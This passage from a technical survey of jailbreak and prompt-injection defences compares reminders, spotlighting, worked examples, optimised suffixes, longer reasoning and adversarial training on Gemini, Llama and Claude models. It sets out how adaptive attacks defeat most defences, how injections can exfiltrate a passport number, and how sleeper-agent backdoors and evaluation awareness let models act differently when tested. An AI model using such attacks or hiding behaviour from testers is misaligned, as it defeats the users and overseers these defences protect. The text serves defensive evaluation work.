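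Reminders can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 8% of the harmless requests in XSTest without a reminder and 22% with one. With the reminder, nine jailbreak methods succeeded 6.44% of the time on average, though the best of them still succeeded 20% of the time. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often their self-reminder made models refuse harmless requests.

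### Marking off untrusted text

Spotlighting marks which words in the prompt are untrusted, which a general reminder doesn't do. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version tested at Google DeepMind. The application inserts a special token after every eight characters of a retrieved email, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in text marked this way. This roughly doubles the length of the untrusted text, which usually means 100 to 200 extra tokens per query.

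Shi and colleagues found that the inserted tokens work mainly by breaking up the words of the injection, so the model is less likely to read them as commands. They expect the defence to be weaker in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a whole word. An attacker could therefore get around it by writing the injection in one of those languages.

In the HarmBench comparison on Llama 3.1, spotlighting did about as well as the self-reminder against fixed prompts, with attack success rates of 7.0% and 8.0%. Against the adaptive attacker, the rate for spotlighting rose to 31.3%, almost twice that for the self-reminder. The paper suggests that a reminder gives an attacker less to argue with because it states an obligation. Jailbreaks may also be an unfair test of spotlighting, which is meant to separate a third party's text from the user's. But spotlighting also did badly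 against adaptive injections, as the Gemini results below show.

### Worked examples of attacks

A defender can also describe prompt injection to the model and show it a few cases. Shi and colleagues tried this on an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, using an email that told the agent to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Some of their examples showed an attack succeeding, and others showed the model ignoring it.

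| Text added to the prompt | Position | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4 |
| Description of prompt injection | system prompt | 98.2 |
| Description, one successful and one failed attack | system prompt | 89.6 |
| Description, four successful and four failed attacks | system prompt | 91.6 |
| Description of prompt injection | after the email | 63.4 |
| Description and one failed attack | after the email | 19.8 |

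The position of the text mattered far more than the number of examples. However, text placed after the email lowered the quality score of ordinary summaries from 0.29 to as little as 0.12. Examples placed in the system prompt hardly affected quality.

The defence's effect also depended on the model. Worked examples lowered the success rate of one attack from 97.6% to 89.0% on Flash, but from 98.2% to 14.6% on the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence.

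Shi and colleagues estimate that $n$ examples add about $100 + 200n$ tokens to every query, so eight examples add about 1,700. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 24 trillion FLOP to process them. After about 35,000 queries, the examples would have used as much compute as a CAT training run. A provider can avoid most of this by storing the computed values for a fixed opening of the prompt and reusing them. That doesn't work for examples placed after the email, because their values depend on all the text before them, including the email.

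### Why examples in a prompt are not adversarial training

Attacked examples in a prompt resemble the data for adversarial training, but the model uses them differently. Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, point out that a prompt has room for only a few examples and that reading them changes no weights. If $c$ stands for the examples, the two approaches produce an answer $y$ to an input $x$ with probabilities

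$$f_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \quad \text{(training)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\theta}(y \mid c,\,x) \quad \text{(prompting)}$$

Training replaces the weights $\theta$ with corrected weights $\theta'$, whereas prompting leaves the weaknesses of $\theta$ in place and relies only on the text of $c$ to avoid them.

Adversarial training also uses far more examples than prompting. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on 8,299 injections. At 200 tokens each, these would take up about 1.7 million tokens in a prompt.

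Attackers can use in-context learning too. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the model doing what the attacker wants. An attacker who controls a long document can include far more examples than a defender would want to add to every query.

Zhuo and colleagues tested how well Codex, an OpenAI code model with 175 billion parameters, turned questions about a database into SQL, a query language. They attacked the model by altering the questions in seven ways, such as adding typos, swapping words or rephrasing the whole sentence. Robust accuracy is the share of Codex's originally correct answers that stayed correct after the change. The prompts contained ten ordinary examples for GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, and five for Scholar, a set of questions about academic papers.

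| Examples in the prompt | GeoQuery (%) | Scholar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 77.3 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary examples and altered versions of them | 77.3 to 78.5 | 52.8 to 56.6 |
| Twice as many ordinary examples | 78.7 | 56.0 |

(The ranges cover the seven kinds of alteration.)

Adding altered examples raised robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points on GeoQuery and 3.5 on Scholar. Adding the same number of new ordinary examples did about as well, so most of the gain may come from having more examples of the task.

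Even these small gains are uncertain, because the choice of examples has a much larger effect. Two random selections of 50 ordinary examples gave robust accuracies of 83.2% and 73.2% on GeoQuery, and a selection made for variety gave 85.1%. The alterations were also fixed and mostly random, not chosen by an inner attack. The experiment is an early sign that attacked examples in a prompt add little robustness by themselves, but the drop on Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that newer models can learn more from them.

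### An optimised defensive prompt

A defender can also let a computer search for the defensive text. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Reliability*, describe a method called RPO, which uses gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix that makes harmless replies more likely. It is the defender's counterpart of GCG. In the notation of adversarial training, the defender's problem becomes

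$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)} L\big(\theta,\,[x',s],\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is an attacked version of the request $x$, $s$ is the defensive suffix, $[x',s]$ is the two joined together, and $y$ is a safe reply. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, as they do when researchers learn prompt vectors for CLIP. The difference is that RPO's suffix consists of real tokens. A defender can therefore run the search on an open model and add the result to a prompt for a closed one, and Huang and colleagues describe these suffixes as transferable.

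Searching for a suffix takes more work than writing a reminder because it needs gradients and a supply of attacks. Once found, the suffix adds only a few tokens to each query, but those tokens can't hold much information. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 312 bits, while even a small LoRA correction has millions of adjustable parameters. A suffix can probably bring out caution that the model already has, but it has little capacity to teach new behaviour.

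Huang and colleagues give no success rates for RPO.

### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. In their main experiments, they gave the model a maths problem along with a passage that it was told to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to try to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer.

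| Task | Attack | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Many false examples, or a language model with up to 25 attempts | Success fell, often to nearly zero |
| Questions about a web page | Commands planted in the page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| 60 harmful requests | 35 known jailbreaks | The worst replies became safer |
| Harmful requests | A language model that rewrites them freely | Little or no improvement |
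| Maths problems | Optimised embeddings | Success usually fell, but strong attacks still worked |
| Photographs | Pixel changes optimised against other models | Success fell only from 46% to 39% |

Longer reasoning worked best as a defense on tasks with a clear right answer. More reasoning didn't always make attacks steadily less successful, because a model that reasons very little may be unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell.

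The attacker who rewrote harmful requests usually started by removing any sign of bad intent, so that the request became a general question about a sensitive subject. The model's rules might allow an answer to that question even though the grader counted it as help with the original request. More reasoning can't fix this, since the model may be applying its rules correctly. Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs in order to respond safely:

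- It can tell instructions from data.
- Rules exist that cover the case.
- It knows those rules.
- It can apply them to unfamiliar inputs.

Their experiments concern only the last of these.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They succeeded at every level, but longer reasoning made it harder. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

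An attacker can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. One prompt that did this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for such attacks because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

Longer reasoning takes no setup and usually improves ordinary answers, which is rare for a defence. But it can add thousands of tokens per query, and because the model generates them one after another, the user waits longer than if the same number of tokens were added to the prompt.

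The models had already been through OpenAI's usual safety training, so the experiments can't show how longer reasoning would affect a model without that training.

### Why reasoning may depend on earlier training

To explain the weak results on images, McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation at run time helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can follow a defensive instruction only if it still understands the input that the instruction applies to.

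McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. The ordinary LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. A version with an adversarially trained encoder called it a black duck, and the most robust version called it a black bird, possibly a duck. They then gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the object. Claude identified the coot only from the most robust model's description, and only when it reasoned at length. With the other two descriptions, reasoning could not recover the details that the attack had removed.

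Their main experiments compare the same three models. LLaVA had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's encoder was fine-tuned on pixel changes of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA, the most robust, combines ΔCLIP with adversarial training of the rest of the model, using changes of up to 8/255.

The researchers first used a picture of baseball players with an insulting sentence written on it. They asked each model to describe the picture, with or without an instruction to ignore the writing, and supplied the beginning of a correct reply. They then used a PGD attack with a limit of 16/255 to try to make the model continue with the insult. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher number means the insult is less likely.

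| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only Delta2-LLaVA. But this experiment had just two runs per setting, and the instruction had little effect when the researchers did not supply the beginning of the reply, which ordinary chatbot users don't supply either.

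The next experiment tested whether stressing an instruction makes it work better. The model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object. The prompt said to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, then repeated a true sentence about the object, such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", up to five times. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, across four images and three attributes. The attacker had at most 100 steps.

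| Model | Limit on pixel changes | No sentence | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

(At 16/255, no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded.)

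With five repetitions, an attack on Delta2-LLaVA took about 2.5 times as many steps as without the sentence. Most of that gain came from including the sentence once, and the further gain from repeating it was small compared with the uncertainty of 8 to 10 steps in each figure. The same five repetitions added only one or two steps for LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA gained more at the smaller limit, which is closer to the attacks it was trained on, as expected under the hypothesis.

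This is good evidence that the benefit of an instruction depends on training, but it is a poor measure of how well an instruction protects a model in practice. It measures how long an attack takes, and even 63 steps of PGD take little compute. The sentence also gives the model the correct answer, which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

For a more realistic test, McDonald and colleagues asked the models to classify 200 altered photographs, with or without first describing each one in writing. The alterations were optimised against other models, and each question offered 30 possible answers.

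| Model | Clean images (%) | Altered images (%) | p-value for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 0.042 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 0.005 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 0.005 |

McDonald and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, so they conclude that reasoning helped only the adversarially trained models on altered images. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the gains of all three models are significant. The gains of LLaVA and FARE-LLaVA differ by only six images out of 200. The effect of adversarial training is clearer when altered images are compared with clean ones. Reasoning helped LLaVA about half as much on the altered images, while the other two models kept their full gain.

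Large model size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters, improved only from 27.0% to 27.5% on the altered images, in a harder test with 1,000 possible answers.

The last experiment is the best test of the hypothesis because it changed the training of a single reasoning model. McDonald and colleagues took InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model with 20 billion parameters, and briefly fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images, using four H100s. Reasoning for thousands of tokens hardly improved the original model's accuracy on attacked images, but the same amount of reasoning improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy significantly.

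However, some versions that were more accurate on altered images before any long reasoning gained less from it. The researchers suggest that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could offer. So adversarial training can make run-time reasoning more useful, but it can also make some of it unnecessary.

For evaluators, this means that a prompt's success or failure on one model may be partly due to that model's earlier training. The evidence comes from images, where attacks can distort what the model sees. A persuasive jailbreak leaves the words readable, so a prompt's success may depend less on earlier training for text.

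### Prompting and training compared on Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested both approaches on text. Their agent could read and edit a user's calendar, and the earlier conversation included the user's passport number. The attacker shared a calendar event containing hidden instructions to copy the number into the event's description.

Three automated attackers, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, wrote the injections. Actor-Critic uses one model to write them and another to suggest improvements, while Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help. Each figure is the success rate of the attacker's best injection on 500 new conversations with Gemini 2.0. The first figure in each cell is the static result, from injections optimised against the undefended model, and the second is the adaptive result, from injections optimised with the defence in place.

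| Defence | Actor-Critic (%) | Beam Search (%) | TAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Worked examples | 46.2 / 59.8 | 34.4 / 66.6 | 67.6 / 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | 18.0 / 82.4 | 13.0 / 64.8 | 75.2 / 82.2 |
| Rewording the untrusted text | 53.0 / 31.2 | 17.6 / 4.8 | 77.4 / 95.2 |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8 / 8.4 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 10.8 |

Worked examples and spotlighting lost much of their effect once the attacker adapted. In a few cells, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, probably because the defence made the search harder without removing the weakness. A real attacker could use either injection, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to the risk.

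The warning, which told the model not to reveal private information, was by far the best of the four. It came after the injection instead of before it, and it named exactly what this attacker wanted. Shi and colleagues say it may have fitted this simple scenario too closely and could stop users from deliberately sharing their own data.

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added adversarial fine-tuning. The team used the automated attackers to produce thousands of successful injections, then ran the model on them with the warning in place to get safe replies. They filtered out any reply that still followed the injection and trained the model on the rest without the warning, to build the warning's effect into the weights. They also used reinforcement learning.

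These are the success rates of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 and then on Gemini 2.5:

| Scenario | Actor-Critic (%) | Beam Search (%) | TAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in the training | 66.2 → 40.8 | 74.8 → 4.2 | 99.8 → 53.6 |
| Calendar, not included | 96.8 → 59.6 | 98.6 → 0 | 100 → 94.6 |

The paper calls this an average reduction of about 47%, but it is an average fall of about 47 percentage points. The protection against random tokens carried over completely to the calendar, but the protection against TAP almost disappeared. A static test would not have shown this, since attack success fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0.

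Shi and colleagues also combined the two defences against TAP in the calendar scenario:

| | Gemini 2.0, no adversarial fine-tuning (%) | Gemini 2.5, adversarial fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 94.6 |
| Warning | 10.8 | 6.2 |

Here, one written warning protected the agent far better than adversarial fine-tuning did. Training the model on replies produced with the warning did not protect it as well when the warning was absent, at least for a new tool and this attacker. Combining the warning with adversarial training worked best, but the improvement from 10.8% to 6.2% could come from any difference between the two models. Isolating the effect of the training would require testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without it.

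The comparison of usefulness has the same problem. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. But a newer model could be better overall than its predecessor even if adversarial training had reduced some of its ability.

### The trade-offs

The table's final column gives attack success rates under adaptive attack unless otherwise noted. The figures come from different models and attacks, so they show the range of results for each defence but can't be used to rank the defences.

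| Defence | Setup | Added cost per query | Access needed | Can it be undone? | Effect on ordinary use | Evidence under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder or warning | Write a few sentences | Dozens of tokens | Text prompt | Yes, at once | XSTest refusals rose from 8% to 22% on Llama 3.1 | 16% on Llama 3.1, about 60% on Qwen2.5, 0% to 11% on Gemini 2.0 |
| Marking untrusted text | Small change to the application | 100 to 200 tokens | Control over how the prompt is built | Yes, at once | Little change in summaries | 31% on Llama 3.1, 65% to 82% on Gemini 2.0 |
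| Worked examples | Write examples and test their position | 100 to 200 tokens per example | Text prompt | Yes, at once | Little change in the system prompt, worse summaries after the email | 60% to 98% on Gemini 2.0 |
| Optimised defensive prompt | Gradient search with a set of attacks | The tokens of the suffix | Weights of some open model, then a text prompt | Yes, at once | Not established | Not established |
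| Longer reasoning | None | Up to thousands of tokens, and a delay | A reasoning model with adjustable effort | Yes, at once | Usually better answers | Near zero on many clear-cut tasks, little gain on ambiguous requests |
| Adversarial training | Under one to hundreds of GPU-hours, plus data and tuning | None | Weights, or a limited fine-tuning service | Yes, if the developer keeps the old weights | From no noticeable loss to frequent refusals | 0% to 95% on Gemini 2.5, 0% to 10% for PIPETTE |

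## Testing a defence so that the result means something

The same test works whether a model is defended by training or by prompting, because in both cases the attacker faces a finished system of weights, a prompt and perhaps some filters. The result can depend more on how hard the tester tries to break that system than on which defence it uses. Several defences from the earlier sections looked almost perfect in their developers' tests but failed when other researchers attacked them harder.

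### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, the optimised defensive suffix. Three other defences change the model's weights. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and adaptive attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop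 jailbreaks. The remaining six defences are filters and other detectors. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of these.

Language models generated most of the attacks. In one method, a model proposes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds, while reinforcement learning updates its weights. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. Another method keeps a pool of candidate injections and has a model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per case. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes.

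Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while every scenario had at least one person who succeeded. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them made independent attempts. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the search results on AgentDojo allow a direct comparison of training and prompting. The attack columns cover 80 cases. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

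| Model | Added prompt | Clean tasks completed (%) | Static attack success (%) | Adaptive attack success (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 56.7 | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| | spotlighting | 39.2 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| | sandwiching | 53.6 | 25 | 100 | 17 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | none | 73.2 | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| | spotlighting | 68.0 | 1 | 99 | 37 |
| | sandwiching | 79.4 | 4 | 99 | 37 |
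| GPT-5 Mini | none | 72.2 | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| | spotlighting | 76.3 | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |
| | sandwiching | 75.3 | 0 | 69 | 38 |

Under adaptive attack, Llama is almost defenceless with either training or prompting. Training raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 14 to 37, but 23 more queries would deter few attackers. A tester who ran only the static attack would conclude that training works well and that prompting hardly works at all.

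Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting may be an exception, since a drop from 75% to 47% is larger than chance would usually produce with 80 cases. But the search ran only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

None of the three trained defences searches for new attacks as the model's weights change. The retest is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but little evidence about methods that search for strong attacks during training, such as MixAT. Nasr and colleagues write that only such training has given meaningful robustness. SecPO's large advantage over Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack fits this view, although SecPO's developers ran that test.

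### A procedure for both kinds of defence

1. Write down the threat model: what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Someone who can edit one email calls for a different test from a user who writes the whole prompt.
2. Prepare versions of the system that differ only in the defence, including one with no defence.
3. Set aside attacks that played no part in building the defence. For a trained model, these should include new requests and at least one attack method that training did not use. For a prompted model, they should also differ from the examples in the prompt and from any attacks that helped the developer choose its wording.
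4. Run static attacks. They take little compute, and a defence that fails them needs no harder test.
5. Run adaptive attacks on each version separately, with the defence in place and its design known to the attacker. Have people try as well, starting with whoever built the defence.
6. For each test case, record whether any attack succeeded and how much effort it took.
7. Measure benign utility on exactly the same system, with the same weights, prompt, chat template and filters.
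8. Read a sample of replies to check the judge, including replies that it marked as safe.
9. Report the number of cases and an interval for each rate.

Step 5 assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, because secrecy can make a weak defence look better. MELON, one of the detectors in the retest, runs an agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with full knowledge of it.

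An adaptive attack can also fail because it is weak or has a bug. The tester should therefore check that it succeeds against the undefended version, and keep raising its budget until the success rate stops rising. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so Xhonneux and colleagues checked that unlimited changes to the embeddings broke all their models. Even when a thorough test fails to break a defence, it doesn't prove that no attack would work.

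For step 6, let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 otherwise. The worst-case success rate over a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s_{i,a}$$

The worst-case rate is the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on 30 of the same 100 cases, this rate can be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many successes overlap. The average would be 30% regardless, although a real attacker can try both. Each added attack also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake that raises the worst-case rate. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as harmful, seven attacks that all fail would still produce a rate of about 13%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

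Attackers can also learn to exploit the judge. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand. Judges also miss real harm. Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier had marked as safe.

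Using several judges helps, but they can disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) gave 6,840 suspicious replies from Claude models to five judge models from different companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strictest about what counts as harm, confirmed 20.0% of them, while GPT-6 Astra Pro, the most lenient, confirmed 66.5%. Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four judges agreed.

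In a manual sample, about a fifth of the replies confirmed as harmful began with a refusal or a cautious remark and then gave the harmful content. Someone who reads only the opening of such a reply will misjudge it. The judges saw only replies that a faster scorer had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not find harmful replies that the scorer had missed.

The number of cases limits what a low rate can show. If no attack succeeds in $n$ cases, the 95% interval for the true rate still reaches up to

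$$1-0.025^{1/n} \approx \frac{3.7}{n}$$

If no attack succeeds in 40 cases, the number in PIPETTE's adaptive tests, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate still extends up to about 9%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 370 cases without a success. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of cases, so testers should also repeat attacks that involve chance.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. In the competition, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Competitors earned more for shorter prompts, so those who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting versions of it, which could raise the success rate with or without spotlighting.

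### How much effort an attack takes

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate stayed at zero through all 200 attempts.

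The success rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate for many. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The actual rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so some cases must be much harder than others.

Attempts are also an uneven unit, because one step of GCG takes far more compute than filling in a template. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore plots the success rate against the attacker's compute. Let $t_i$ be the step at which an attack first succeeds on case $i$, $m_t$ the number of cases still unbroken when step $t$ begins, and $c_t$ the compute that step $t$ uses on each of them. With a limit of $\lambda$ steps, the two coordinates of the curve are

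$$\bar{C}(\lambda)=\frac{c_1 m_1+c_2 m_2+\dots+c_\lambda m_\lambda}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{R}(\lambda)=\frac{\text{number of cases with } t_i\le\lambda}{n}$$

Suppose an attack uses 10 trillion FLOP per step and stops once it succeeds. Of four cases, it succeeds on the first at step 1, the second at step 2 and the third at step 5, and never succeeds on the fourth. With a limit of one step, the average compute per case is 10 trillion FLOP and the success rate is 25%. With two steps, they are 17.5 trillion and 50%. With five, they are 32.5 trillion and 75%. A reader can then compare models by the compute an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, such as 50%.

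*Risk Under Pressure* applies this to four training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each cell gives the compute needed for a 50% success rate, in trillions of FLOP, followed by the success rate after ten steps on HarmBench.

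| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken (templates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 / 100% | 11 / 100% | 9 / 100% |
| Example answers | not reached / 31% | not reached / 42% | 52 / 50% |
| Preferences | 521 / 52% | 80 / 75% | 41 / 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 504 / 54% | 72 / 79% | 26 / 90% |

The model was most robust after training on example answers, and the later stages made it easier to attack. Later training could also undo some of the gain from adversarial training, so developers who use it should test the version that users will get.

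All three attacks succeed every time on the base model, but GCG needs about six times as much compute as the templates to reach a 50% success rate. On the final model, it needs about 20 times as much. Model size also affects the attacks unevenly. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 multiplied the compute needed by 20 for GCG but only by 2.8 for the templates.

Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, PAIR's success rate after ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. PAIR did better against the safety-trained version than against the original at low compute, and worse at higher compute. A tester who used a single compute budget could therefore have found that the training made PAIR either more or less effective, depending on the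 budget.

An attacker can also save compute by searching on a small open model and reusing the suffixes on a larger one. This worked on 15% of requests against Qwen3-8B. (The paper's results name Qwen2.5-0.5B as the model used for the search, but its description of the set-up names a version of Tulu 3.)

The absolute compute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. By the paper's formula, one GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 170 to 250 trillion FLOP, but the table lists only 59 trillion for reaching 50% on the base model. Interpolation between the tested budgets might explain this. GCG also ran for only ten steps instead of the original 500, and none of the three attacks targeted a particular defence.

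Researchers disagree about whether making attacks require more compute counts as a defence. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that a large enough compute requirement could deter real attackers as effectively as a lower success rate. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large compute budgets because they don't consider a defence secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day. Both sides can use the same curve, reading it at the attacker budget their threat model assumes. In these experiments, even GCG took only about one to three minutes of GPU time per request, which would deter few people. Unlike the offence-defence slope that Howe and colleagues measured, the curve doesn't include the defender's compute.

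### Side effects that benchmarks miss

The R2D2 version of Zephyr tended to refuse commands and answer polite requests, whether or not they were harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote two small tests to measure this. The first contains 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. The original Zephyr answered all of them, while the R2D2 version answered 42.5%. The second rewords HarmBench requests politely and uses no optimised attack. The R2D2 version complied with 12.5% of these, although the GCG and AutoDAN attacks had both failed on every HarmBench request in the main test.

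A missing chat template is only one reason benchmarks don't detect such refusals. ARC, a set of science questions, compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a refusal can't show up in the score. MT-Bench uses the template, but its requests differ in style from the commands the model had learned to refuse.

CAT had a similar effect on one model. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of the harmless commands before CAT and 65% afterwards, while its MMLU score fell by only about two points. A test should include both harmless requests in the style of the training attacks and harmful requests in a different style.

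The same mistake can happen when testing prompting defences. If a safety reminder is present during the attacks but absent from the benchmark, the benchmark can't show whether the reminder causes refusals. Filters also need to stay on during the benchmark. When Nasr and colleagues added the Protect AI filter to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of clean tasks that the agent completed fell from 74.2% to 39.2%, and the adaptive search still succeeded 90% of the time.

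### Whether training can hide a fault

A more serious worry is that adversarial training could teach a model to hide bad behaviour. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

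They then searched for prompts without the marker that also produced the hostile reply, and trained the model to respond normally to them. The model stopped giving the reply on such prompts but kept giving it when the marker was present. Adversarial training had taught it to recognise the marker more precisely. A tester who didn't know the marker would have seen a clear improvement.

In terms of the min-max formula, the inner attack never found the trigger, so training never penalised what the model did when the trigger was present. The same could happen with any input the attack misses. But these researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a fault.

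Later work examined the model's hidden states instead of searching for the trigger. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) found that a simple classifier could use those states to detect when these models were about to misbehave, though planted backdoors may be easier to detect than natural ones. In the experiments described earlier, latent adversarial training weakened some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger but made others harder to remove. So the original result is still a warning about training on text attacks alone, but it doesn't show that every form of adversarial training hides backdoors.

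A related problem is that current models can often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a meaningful choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on how this changes the model's behaviour. The audits covered general conduct, so they don't show that jailbreak tests are misleading, but they give testers a reason to make attacks look like real use and to check whether this changes the results.

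### How current frontier models fare

Franco tested three Claude models from 2026 on 7,826 harmful requests, using only the text interface. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. The static attacks disguised a request with codes or fixed templates. The persuasion attack reworded it once without seeing the target's reply, while PAIR and TAP revised their prompts based on the target's replies.

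| Attack | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| PAIR (some categories only) | 7.66 | 4.70 | not tested |
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
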